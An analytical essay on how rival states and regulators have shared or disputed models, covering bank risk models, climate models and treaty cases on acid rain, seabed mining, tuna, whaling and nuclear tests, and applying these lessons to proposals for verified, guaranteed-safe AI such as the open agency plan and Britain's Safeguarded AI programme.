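- The disconnect between required capital and actual losses was larger under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more quantities themselves.
- Banks charged higher interest on the loans under approved models, even though their reported risk was lower. This suggests that the lending staff knew about the risk.
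- The supervisor had approved the best-tested models first, so one would have expected those models to be more accurate.

Behn and colleagues found that the default estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new rules. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The researchers compare this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it. They do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. A bank with many reasonable ways to judge a borrower may lean towards the cheaper ones without anybody writing down a false number.

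### Audits, floors and models built by the regulator

The European Central Bank (ECB) audited the models of the largest euro-area banks and reported more than 5,000 findings (ECB, 2021). For the models it investigated, its corrections raised risk-weighted assets, the figure on which capital requirements depend, by 12%, or about €275 billion. Supervisors had already approved these models with many faults uncorrected.

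The Basel Committee, where supervisors from major economies agree on standards, chose a cruder safeguard in 2017. It decided that calculations based on a bank's own models cannot fall below 72.5% of the result of regulators' standard method. If the standard method gives €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million, the bank has to count €72.5 million. This floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, but it does not make the model more accurate, and it penalises a bank whose loans really are as safe as its model estimates.

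International agreement on the floor has not held completely. RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) summarises a US proposal from March 2026 that would stop banks from using their own models for credit risk, which is stricter than a floor. But banks could still use them for market risk, the risk of trading losses, and according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* the 72.5% floor would not apply there. *US blows the floors off Basel III* describes how US regulators had fought hard for floors in the international standard. Bloomberg Law (2026) reported that the plan was already prompting calls for similar relief in Europe. On 1 December, according to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules.

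The regulator can also build the model itself. In its yearly stress test, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. Banks can't bias these models in their own favor, but they have complained that they can't check them. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve voted six to one to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell, 2026). Openness helps outsiders find errors, but it also shows banks which loans have losses that the models underestimate, and banks can then make more of those loans.

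### If AI developers build the models that certify them

An AI developer selling a controller would be in a similar position to the banks, as would a government whose national company built it. Suppose the true yearly risk of a large blackout is 1.3 in 1,000. The developer's model could understate that risk by a quarter, in line with the German estimates, even if each number in it looked defensible on its own. The estimate would then be just under 1 in 1,000, and the controller would pass.

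The problem is worse for the grid than for German banks, because neither a supervisor nor a rival could use outcomes to correct the developer. The banks made many thousands of estimates, and researchers could later count the defaults. Large blackouts are so rare that nobody could detect a 25% understatement from even centuries of records.

Keeping developers out would be a poor solution, since they know the controller best. The experience with banks suggests some better ones:

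- Give the job of estimating a hazard to people who gain nothing from a low figure. If the developer's engineers also estimated failure rates for the same type of relay on a foreign grid, the governments could check whether the figures were lower at home.
- Look for other signs of what the developer believes, as the researchers did with interest rates. A developer that reports a tiny risk but refuses to accept liability for blackouts may not trust its own figure.
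- Set a floor. If a standard model written by engineers from both states puts the risk at 2 in 1,000, a floor of 72.5% would not let any developer's model report less than 1.45, and the controller would fail.

The floor is probably the most useful of these for rivals, because it does not require anyone to prove bad faith. But the two governments would first have to agree on the standard model. They would also have to keep the floor once it became inconvenient, which has been hard even for bank regulators from friendly countries.

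### Climate models and joint assessment

Climate scientists use models from many countries without choosing one. National centres build the models in countries including the United States, China, Russia, Japan and several in Europe. Through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995, the centres run the same experiments and publish the results in a common format. In one experiment, they suddenly quadruple the carbon dioxide in each model's atmosphere. In another, they simulate the climate since 1850, and researchers can compare the results with measurements. Around 50 modelling groups took part in the sixth round.

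The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) then assesses the published research, including these results. Scientists write the reports, and experts and governments comment on drafts. The panel does not run or certify climate models.

Climate models have a good record of predicting global temperature, the quantity that scientists have studied most. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of it, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Ten were consistent with the measurements, and 14 were once the researchers adjusted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. But global temperature is an average over the whole planet and many years, whereas a blackout depends on rare local events, so this success is weak evidence that a grid model would predict one.

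### The hot models

In the sixth round, several models warmed much more than scientists thought plausible. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles, ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C across the models, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous round. In its 2021 report, the IPCC used several kinds of evidence, including past warming and ancient climates, and concluded that the value was likely between 2.5 and 4 °C.

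The hot models were not generally bad. Much of their extra warming came from changes in how they represented clouds, and some of these changes had made the simulated clouds more realistic. CESM2, a leading American model, reproduces today's climate well, but its simulation of the last ice age was more than 11 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate, almost twice the cooling that geological evidence suggests. Testing the model against present conditions did not reveal an error that appeared in a very different climate.

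Earlier IPCC reports mostly weighted all climate models equally. The 2021 report instead adjusted its temperature projections to agree with observed warming and the assessed range of climate sensitivity. Hausfather and colleagues (2022) warned in *Nature* that other researchers were still averaging all the models, which exaggerated the warming in their studies.

Two governments with several grid models would face the same choice, but with more at stake. The state that wants the controller would argue that the most pessimistic model overstates the risk. It would help to agree beforehand on a test for excluding a model, such as how well it predicts disturbances that its builders have not seen. Even then, exclusion suits a best estimate better than a safety proof. The IPCC could give the hot models less weight and still describe very high warming as unlikely but possible. If a certificate must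 cover every plausible model and the one removed happens to be right, the certificate no longer guarantees that the real grid is safe.

### Why shared code weakens agreement

Agreement between 50 groups is weaker evidence than it would be if each had worked alone, because they share a great deal of code. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) reconstructed the ancestry of 167 climate models, past and present, and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often behave alike. British, Australian and South Korean models in the sixth round used versions of the same British atmosphere code, and all but one of them had sensitivities above 4 °C. The same few thousand lines of cloud code may have caused much of this high sensitivity, so counting the three countries' results as separate warnings could overstate the evidence.

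The effect on the evidence can be large. If n models have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then averaging the models reduces the error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models would. With 30 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.9. Adding more models with the same correlation can never bring it above 2.

Shared code does not always produce the same result. Norway's model took most of its atmosphere from CESM2 but had a sensitivity of about 2.5 °C, half that of CESM2, partly because it uses a different ocean model. Sharing code also helps because more people read it and find bugs. For the grid, the two governments could let their teams share data formats and tested components but require them to write separate models of the parts they know least about, such as how protection relays and solar inverters behave in a disturbance.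 An auditor should ask what each model was derived from before treating agreement between the two as evidence.

### Governments approve the summary

In the last stage of an IPCC assessment, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must reach consensus on every sentence, in a meeting that can last more than a week. The scientists who wrote the report attend and can reject wording that contradicts it. In 2021 all 195 member governments, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, approved the summary on the physical science of climate change. None could easily dispute its statements afterwards, because their own delegates had approved them.

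This gives rival states a say without letting them rewrite the science, and it is one reason proposals for international AI bodies often cite the IPCC. Consensus also gives every government a veto over the summary. In 2014, delegates could not agree on figures showing emissions by country income group, because such groupings might affect later negotiations over who should cut emissions. The figures were accurate, but they were left out of the summary and appeared only in the longer report.

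Scientists can still consult the longer report, so the omission did limited damage. A verifier, however, has only the model that the governments approve. If delegates removed the relay settings near a military base because one side found them too sensitive, the verifier would still complete the proof without them.

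## Treaties in which rival states shared or disputed a model

IPCC delegates negotiate the wording of a summary, but in a few other talks, governments that distrusted each other had to accept a model's numbers, or a formula for converting a measurement into the quantity a treaty limits. The best-known cases concern acid rain, seabed mining, fisheries and nuclear tests. They differ in who built the model, who could inspect it, what it was used to decide and how the parties settled disputes about it. In several cases, agreeing on the model did not lead the parties to agree on policy.

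There are too few cases to show how often models help, and people wrote about these ones because the model mattered. Talks in which delegates ignored a model left far fewer records. The models were also narrower than those certificates for AI systems would need, and they dealt with slower processes. They covered yearly emissions, the profits of a mine, a few animal species and the size of an explosion, and negotiators could spend ten years arguing about an error.

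### The acid rain model

By the 1980s, acid rain had wiped out the fish in thousands of lakes. Much of the sulphur behind it came from power stations in other countries, some of them across the Iron Curtain. Countries on both sides had signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979, and in 1985 many of them each agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they agreed on this cut without an integrated model.

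For the next agreement, the states had the RAINS model, which the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had begun to build in 1983. Scientific organisations from East and West funded the institute, and its researchers came from many countries. Hordijk and Amann (2007) argue in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* that the model therefore avoided the suspicion it would have faced if only Russian or only Swedish researchers had built it. Both led work on RAINS, so they had reason to describe it favourably.

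The model combines three calculations:

1. For each country, it estimates future emissions from energy use, and the cost of each possible cut.
2. It estimates how much of each country's sulphur comes down in each part of Europe.
3. It compares the total in each area with the critical load, the amount of acid that the local soil and water can take every year without long-term damage. Limestone soils can take a lot, granite soils very little.

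In simplified form, the computer looks for the cheapest set of national emissions E₁, E₂, … that satisfies, for every area j,

a₁ⱼE₁ + a₂ⱼE₂ + … + bⱼ ≤ Lⱼ

Here a₁ⱼ is the share of country 1's emissions that falls on area j, bⱼ is sulphur from other sources, and Lⱼ is the target for the area, which may be its critical load. Suppose that 30% of country A's sulphur falls on a sensitive group of lakes, but only 10% of country B's. Cutting emissions by one tonne costs €500 in A and €300 in B. Keeping one tonne out of the lakes then costs about €1,670 if A makes the cut and €3,000 if B does, so A should act first even though its cuts cost more per tonne emitted.

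This kind of result changed what the governments negotiated about. They had been heading for a 60% cut for every country. According to Hordijk and Amann, targeted cuts saved several billion euros a year compared with that plan. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one, the share of ecosystems receiving more sulphur than their critical load fell from 30% in 1990 to 7%. With minor changes, that scenario became the basis of the protocol that governments signed in Oslo in 1994.

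Governments could inspect nearly everything. IIASA went through the input data with each country in bilateral meetings and put the information online, and officials could learn in a few hours to run their own scenarios. A government that disliked a result could therefore challenge a particular number, such as the cost of cleaning up its power stations, without rejecting the whole model. IIASA is now the convention's designated centre for this kind of modelling, and the model's successor, GAINS, supported the 2012 revision of a later protocol.

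Countries that agreed on the model could still bargain over policy. Britain, for example, got until 2010 to reach its full 80% cut. Hordijk and Amann accept that no model can determine whether to help the worst-affected areas first or spread the benefits evenly. They report that Europe's sulphur emissions fell by more than 60% in 20 years, but the model was only partly responsible. Changes in energy use also reduced emissions, and much of Eastern Europe's heavy industry closed after 1989.

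RAINS could also be somewhat wrong without much harm. If it overstated a country's share of the sulphur in a lake by a tenth, that country paid a little too much, but the lake still became less acidic, and the parties could correct the figure in later protocols. An error of a tenth can decide whether an AI system meets a certificate's limit of 1 in 1,000.

### The seabed mining model

Potato-sized lumps of metal ore cover parts of the deep Pacific floor. In the 1970s, companies from a few rich countries hoped to mine them. The United Nations had declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of humankind, so developing countries wanted a share of the proceeds. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, which began in 1973, delegates had to decide how much a mining company should pay to a new international authority. Nobody had ever run such a mine, so nobody knew how much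 a company could afford.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, published a cost model in 1978. It followed an imaginary mining project from exploration to closure and calculated its rate of return. Delegates could enter a proposed set of fees and see the effect on profits.

The timing of payments turned out to matter a great deal. Suppose a company needs a return of 15% a year to satisfy its investors, while the authority discounts future money at only 5% a year. The authority has asked for $60 million before mining starts. If it accepts $150 million ten years later instead, the payment costs the company the equivalent of $37 million today and is worth $92 million to the authority. Both gain from the later payment, but delegates who argue only about the size of the fee are unlikely to notice this.

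The developing countries had good reason to distrust this model, since it came from an American university with American government funding. In *The computer as mediator* (1982), Sebenius, who had served in the US delegation, examined why such models sometimes succeed anyway and argued that they have to look independent and credible. The MIT team worked outside the delegations, had published its method, and answered delegates' questions at informal seminars that church groups helped organise. The model's results were also awkward for both sides. The large early fees some developing countries wanted could make a mine unprofitable, but a mine could pay more than the companies had suggested.

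Sebenius adds that models have a diplomatic advantage, because a delegation that changes its position in response to one can say it was "convinced" without admitting that it conceded anything to an opponent.

By 1980 the delegates had agreed on detailed payment terms. A company could pay only a charge on production, which started at 5% of the value of the processed metals and later rose to 12%. Or it could pay a smaller charge plus a share of its profits, and that share rose from 35% to as much as 70% as the mine became more profitable. With the second option, the delegates didn't need to agree on a forecast, because the payments would depend on the mine's actual profits. Developing countries that expected huge profits could look forward to a large share of them, and companies that feared poor ones knew they would pay little in that case. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that a later study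 by Sebenius considers such differences in the parties' estimates of probability and in their aversion to risk.

The Reagan administration reviewed the whole treaty after taking office in 1981. Despite the agreement on fees, the United States voted against it in April 1982, and President Reagan announced in July that the country would not sign. *Law of the Sea Forum* recounts that the objections concerned the seabed mining provisions, including limits on production, the compulsory transfer of technology, the voting rules of the authority's council and the possibility that other states could later amend the rules without American consent. A cost model could estimate what some of these provisions would cost a company, but it couldn't determine how much control a government should give up.

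In 1994 a further agreement changed the seabed rules enough for most industrial countries to join. It also set aside the detailed payment terms that the model had helped to produce, so no mine has operated under them. The United States has still not joined the convention. *The false promise of deep-sea mining* (Champatsingh, 2025) reports that in 2025 the country moved towards mining the international seabed outside the authority's process. Commercial mining had still not begun, although delegates in the 1970s had expected it within a decade or two. ANU's *Who governs the deep sea?* describes the division of revenues among member states as one of the major sticking points in past negotiations. The MIT model could not help with that question either, because it covered only the company's finances.

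### The tuna dispute

Southern bluefin tuna are valuable fish that migrate across several oceans. By the 1980s, heavy fishing had reduced them to a small fraction of their original numbers. In 1994 Australia, Japan and New Zealand set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) to agree on a yearly catch limit. Japan soon wanted a higher limit, but Australia and New Zealand thought the stock was still in danger. The three could not agree on a change, so the limit stayed the same.

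Much of the scientific dispute was about how to interpret the same catch records. Suppose ships once caught 2.5 fish per thousand hooks in all 100 squares of a map. Now they visit only 60 squares and catch 2 fish per thousand hooks there. If the other 40 squares hold as many fish per square as those 60, the stock has fallen by 20%. If the other 40 hold none, it has fallen by 52%. Scientists can't tell from the records how far the stock has fallen, because nobody fished in those 40 squares.

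Japan proposed to find out by fishing there, in addition to its normal quota. When Australia and New Zealand refused, it went ahead alone in 1998 and 1999. They suspected the experiment was mainly a way to catch more fish, and took Japan to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. In August 1999 the tribunal said it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, and ordered all three countries to keep to their last agreed limits. A year later an arbitration panel decided it had no jurisdiction and cancelled the order, without either body having decided which model of the stock was right.

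The commission then tried to agree on a rule for setting the limit instead of on a model. The CCSBT traces this approach to a breakdown in its decision-making. From 2002 its scientists, with help from independent experts, developed what fisheries scientists call a management procedure. The method works as follows, and a description by ICCAT, the commission for Atlantic tunas, covers the central steps:

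1. Scientists write many rival models of the fish and the fishery. These include the versions that each government believes.
2. They write each candidate rule as a complete computer program. It takes in only the data that people will really have, such as survey counts and catch rates, and returns a catch limit.
3. They pick one of the rival models and simulate a year. Fish breed and die, ships catch some of them, and the computer generates survey data with realistic errors.
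4. The rule turns these data into the next limit. It has no access to the true number of simulated fish.
5. They repeat this for several decades, and then for all the other models.
6. They compare the rules by how much fish they allow people to catch, how often the stock collapses and how sharply the limit changes. Governments choose a rule and agree in advance to follow it.

A toy example shows why this can end an argument. Two governments agree that there are 100,000 tonnes of fish. One believes that the stock would grow by 10% a year without fishing, and the other believes 3%. The first proposes a fixed catch of 5,000 tonnes a year. The alternative is to catch 2% of whatever the latest survey finds. After ten years, the stock would be:

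| Rule | If growth is 10% | If growth is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed catch of 5,000 tonnes | 180,000 tonnes | 77,000 tonnes |
| 2% of the surveyed stock | 216,000 tonnes | 110,000 tonnes |
| 2% of the surveyed stock, but every survey counts 50% too many fish | 197,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |

If the pessimist is right, the fixed catch would wipe out the stock in about 31 years. The 2% rule avoids this even with a badly biased survey, and neither government has to admit that it was wrong about growth. The optimist gives up some fish at first, but under its own model the catch more than doubles within ten years.

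For the real fishery, the scientists ran one of the final candidates through 2,000 scenarios drawn from their main set of models, plus extra tests with less likely assumptions. They gave the CCSBT results for different rebuilding periods and different limits on how fast the quota could change, and left the political choices to its member governments. The governments asked for a 70% chance that the spawning stock, then at about 5% of its unfished level, would reach 20% of that level by 2035. The quota could change by at most 3,000 tonnes at a time.

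They also had a strong incentive to finish. Under a resolution described in CCSBT's *Adoption of a Management Procedure*, if they had not finalised a rule, the catch limit would by default have fallen from about 9,400 tonnes to between 5,000 and 6,000 tonnes in 2012. Fishing countries would have lost more than a third of their quotas on average. The commission adopted the rule in October 2011.

The rule has worked well so far. The catch limit has roughly doubled, to about 20,600 tonnes a year for 2024 to 2026, and scientists estimated in 2023 that the spawning stock had recovered to about 23% of its unfished level. The rule doesn't account for all of the recovery, because the commission had already cut quotas before adopting it.

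False data nearly ruined the effort. In 2006, when an earlier version of the rule was almost ready, a review of Japanese fish markets indicated that fishing crews had caught far more tuna than Japan had reported for many years. Figures from Australian tuna farms were also in doubt. The commission halved Japan's quota, and the scientists had to rebuild their models. They later tested the candidate rules against several possible levels of unreported catch, which is a sensible approach when nobody can verify a partner's data. Relay settings on the shared grid could be tested the same way, as long as the range of errors tested included the real one.

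The method also includes a yearly check, similar to a runtime monitor. Scientists test whether the latest observations still fall within the range that the simulations produced, and the commission can override the rule if they do not. The commission has had to replace the rule once, after the aerial survey of young fish that the rule depended on ended. It adopted a successor in 2019, and *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna* (Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh, 2025) reviews how scientists developed it.

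Testing a rule against rival models resembles proving a limit over a credal set, and both cover only the models that somebody wrote down. But the standard for testing is much lower, since a rule with a 70% chance of success, averaged over many models, still fails in many cases. Fishery managers can accept this because a stock declines over years and the next quota can correct the last one.

### The whaling rule that nobody switched on

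The International Whaling Commission developed a rule of this kind earlier. It voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, and its scientists then looked for a safer way to set quotas. Five teams developed competing rules and tested them in 100-year simulations. Some simulations assumed that whalers had killed twice as many whales as they had reported. This precaution proved wise in the 1990s, when Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had secretly killed more than 100,000 whales.

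The winning rule, the Revised Management Procedure, needs only past catches and estimates of whale numbers from surveys. It allows no catch from a stock that has fallen below 54% of its original size. The scientists recommended it unanimously, but the commission did not accept it at its 1993 meeting, and the chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the rule in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial quota.

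The official reason was that governments first wanted a system of inspectors and observers, and talks about that system had reached an impasse by 2007. But several governments also opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were, so a better model could not change their position. In contrast, all the members of the tuna commission wanted to keep fishing, so each could benefit from a rule that was expected to allow larger catches later. Sebenius found a similar limit on what models can do in negotiations where the parties' values clash.

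Norway objected to the ban and sets its own quotas with a version of the rule. Japan left the commission in 2019 and says it bases its quotas on the rule too. So the two main commercial whaling countries use the commission's method outside its control. Governments that accepted the method on technical grounds condemn both countries for whaling.

### Measuring Soviet nuclear tests

Unlike the parties to the tuna dispute, who could all observe the same fish, the United States and the Soviet Union argued in the 1970s and 1980s about the size of nuclear explosions when only the country that set off each one knew its true size.

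The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was a political compromise. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and the secretary of defence insisted on 150.

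Each side would check the other with distant earthquake sensors. An explosion sends out pressure waves, called P waves, and from their strength seismologists calculate a magnitude. A formula then converts the magnitude into a yield, the energy of the explosion in kilotons. The US Air Force ran the American monitoring network, and the exact constants in its formula were secret. But outside scientists could build their own versions from published data. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, use this formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada:

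log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The formula is a small model, and it was valid only for places with geology like Nevada's. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, explained in 1988 that the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and the Nevada formula greatly overestimates its size.

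American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island where the rock transmits seismic waves similarly well. The Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

To correct for the difference, analysts subtract a number, called the bias, from the magnitude of a Soviet test before they apply the formula. Since the formula is logarithmic, small changes in this number have large effects. The biggest Soviet tests of the period had magnitudes of about 6.2:

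| Bias subtracted | Yield from the Nevada formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 631 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

With no correction, the test looks like a violation by a factor of four. With a correction of 0.45, which Evernden and Marsh preferred for Kazakhstan, it is close to the limit. They thought small errors in the formula or in their assumptions about the rock could explain the remaining excess. Lynn Sykes and colleagues used their own formula with a bias of 0.35 and got an average of about 150 kilotons for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. A bias value is therefore hard to interpret without the formula it was used with.

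### How a cautious number became an accusation

The United States began to observe the limit in 1976, and its analysts soon reported Soviet tests far above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

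That was a reasonable choice for an agency afraid of missing a violation, but a bad basis for accusing another state of one, because it made tests near the limit look illegal. From 1981 to 1990 the American government used the resulting estimates to charge the Soviet Union with "likely" violations. Whether a bound errs on the safe side depends on its use, and this one was used both to avoid missing violations and to allege them.

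Officials also misdescribed the random error. They said that seismic estimates had an uncertainty of a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence Department witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or below. It would have been just as likely to be measured at 600 or above. If the errors were independent, the chance of two such tests both being measured at 150 or below would have been less than 1 in 1,600.

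Better methods could reduce the random error. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, their combination has a factor of

F = K^(1/√Z)

With K = 2, two methods give about 1.6 and three give about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that using more methods doesn't reduce the bias, which pushes all the estimates for a site in the same direction.

The agency also compared Soviet and American tests. When analysts applied a low bias value to the Soviet tests, about 10 of more than 200 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. The same estimation method put roughly as many American tests above 150 kilotons. If a country often tests right at a limit, measurement error alone will put some of its estimated yields above it. The agency concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

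### The joint experiment

The obvious solution was to calibrate the Soviet site by measuring an explosion there whose yield both sides knew. The treaty provided for part of this by requiring the two countries, once both had ratified it, to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area. But the US Senate would not ratify a treaty it thought nobody could verify, so the data that would have improved verification stayed secret.

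Even the exchange might not have been enough. Many experts doubted the value of the yields the Soviet Union reported, because the treaty included no independent way to check them and a state can't clear itself just by stating a value, even if it knows the true one.

In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to measure an American nuclear test, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration wanted to show the value of CORRTEX, a method of measuring yield that needs access to the site. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the engineers estimate the yield from how fast it shortens. But if they misjudge the distance between cable and bomb by one metre, the estimate is off by about 50 kilotons.

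The Nevada result was embarrassing because CORRTEX reportedly put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. Distant Soviet sensors put it at 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. American officials said the test was below the limit, and they were probably right, since CORRTEX has an uncertainty of about 30%. They had given Soviet tests with a similar measured excess much less benefit of the doubt.

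The two governments then negotiated new verification rules, which combined data exchange with seismic and on-site measurements of larger tests. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it came into force that December, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the joint experiments with bringing about ratification.

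Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that the measurement dispute was mostly a cover for a dispute about policy. The Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing, and arguing about verification delayed pressure for a complete ban. They have some strong evidence. In 1988 the administration told Congress that seismic stations on Soviet territory would serve no practical purpose, yet also complained that there were too few data to support seismic methods. A former Pentagon official wrote that some in the government saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, because time spent on it slowed the move towards a ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that was a party to the argument, having agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1986 to install seismic stations around the Kazakh site.

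Both accounts are probably partly right. The experiment gave each government a measurement it had made itself on the other's territory, something no scientific paper could provide. But scientists had established the need for a larger correction more than ten years earlier, and the charges faded only as the Cold War was ending. The United States also refused to publish the yields it had received, even though the Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to their release, so outside seismologists couldn't use them to check the formula.

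The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would end all nuclear tests, in 1996, but the Senate voted it down in 1999, partly because of doubts about verification. By then, rival states had agreed on how to measure large tests, and the doubts concerned much smaller explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment had found that sensors outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and no known method could reliably distinguish the faint signal from those of small earthquakes and mining blasts.

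## Current proposals for AI and the prospects of agreement between rival states

To monitor large nuclear tests, two rivals had to agree on how seismic waves travel through the rock under a few test sites. By contrast, the most ambitious plan for guaranteed-safe AI would have many countries review a model of almost everything that could cause a catastrophe. Its author hoped for an international consortium by 2029, but the British programme that grew out of the plan has since moved away from that goal.

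### The open agency plan

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, outlined the plan in December 2022. He called it an "open agency" because many people and specialised AI systems would share the work, instead of one autonomous AI. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, explained it at greater length, and he checked their text. For the shared grid, it would work roughly like this:

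1. AI systems called modellers read scientific papers and data and propose pieces of a formal world model. Engineers review the pieces, much as programmers review each other's code.
2. Version-control software records every edit. It shows which parties have approved or rejected each piece, where one party relies on another's judgement, and where they have agreed to disagree.
3. Other AI systems help each party to write down what it wants and what it refuses to risk. They also look for outcomes that satisfy the written rules but that people would hate.
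4. An AI system searches for controllers that do well in the model, and a verifier checks them.
5. A "bargaining solver" calculates how much each party would gain from each controller. It picks one that no alternative could improve on for one party without making another worse off.
6. The parties read reports on the chosen controller and on what would happen without it, then decide together whether to use it.

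The plan does not fix a bargaining rule. A common one, due to the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains and picks the largest product:

| Controller | Gain for state A | Gain for state B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −2 | Excluded, because B loses |
| Balanced | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Cautious | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The solver picks the balanced controller. According to Dalrymple, the parties could contribute "even differing world-models", so each could calculate its gains with its own model. Two states could then choose a controller without agreeing on the facts, but each could also benefit from misstating them. If B exaggerated the balanced controller's blackout risk in its model, so that B's gain appeared to be 1 instead of 3, the product would drop to 6 and the solver would pick the cautious controller, which B prefers.

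For the final decision, davidad suggests something like a weighted majority vote. With only two parties, the one with more weight would always win, so rivals would insist on unanimity. Kolly and Segerie also ask who the parties would be (countries, companies, religions or future generations, for example) and who would set their weights.

Dalrymple agreed that the model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that cost several billion dollars. The modellers would go through about 2 million scientific papers. If each paper led to an hour of human review, the work would take 1,000 person-years and cost about $200 million, at $200,000 per person-year. That fits easily within the budget. But no paper lists the relay settings on the grid, and measuring these and similar details could cost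 far more.

One reader of Kolly and Segerie's explanation asked whether the world model would have to include every undiscovered software flaw that an AI system might exploit. If not, all the computers around the system might have to be replaced with verified ones, which would add to the cost. Another reader replied that verifiers can use conservative approximations and reject anything that might be an exploit. This would avoid the need to list the flaws, but a verifier that treats every ordinary computer as possibly exploitable would reject many harmless controllers.

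### Competing models in place of one

*Gaia Network*, a 2023 proposal, also aims for a shared store of knowledge but without a single agreed version. As on the Web, anyone could publish a model of the part of the world they know best. Several models of the same thing could compete, and users would choose whichever predicted best for them. The network would measure how much each model improved predictions, which could determine what its contributors earn. It would also keep all earlier contributions, so users could later give less weight to models that turned out to be poor.

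The proponents built a prototype for land use and agriculture in 2023. They doubt that scientists could scale up CERN's kind of collaboration by a factor of 1,000. They argue that their network would resist bad models because a useful network attracts contributors, who then correct more errors. They call this argument heuristic and say they are still seeking direct evidence for it.

The argument is plausible for forecasts of electricity demand, which users can check every day, but much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a large blackout is 1 in 100 each year, and one model gets this right while another puts the chance at zero. The second model's prediction is slightly better in every year without a blackout, and it has about a 60% chance of still being ahead after 50 years. The network could give the two governments many candidate models, but the governments would still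 have to decide which ones a certificate must cover.

### How Britain's programme changed course

Dalrymple took a version of his plan to the British research agency ARIA, which launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. Its original thesis described a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only within verified limits. Teams of people would audit the world models, which would then serve as the "root of trust" for certificates. ARIA wanted the modelling tools to be open source because it hoped they would become the basis of a "global assurance mechanism" through which different actors could check each other's certificates.

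ARIA planned to keep the AI systems that would write the world models and proofs inside one secure British organisation, because they could also help people misuse AI. This was a reasonable precaution, but a rival state would have had the proof checker without the AI best able to find omissions in the world model. ARIA also looked for partners particularly in countries whose citizens do not need British security clearance to research sensitive subjects. These include the United States and Japan, but not China or Russia.

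The thesis used game theory to explain how the programme might still lead to wider cooperation. In a game called a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but a hunter who doubts the other will chase a hare instead. ARIA imagined countries or companies deciding whether to use superhuman AI only with safety guarantees until they had built defences against dangerous AI. It thought most people expected this approach to take 30 years of research and yield 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI, in which case nobody would want to cooperate. If they expected 13 years and 6% instead, cooperating would be rational for anyone who expected the others to cooperate too. ARIA intended successful demonstrations to change these expectations. But the game leaves out the possibility that states that want to cooperate may still disagree about the world model.

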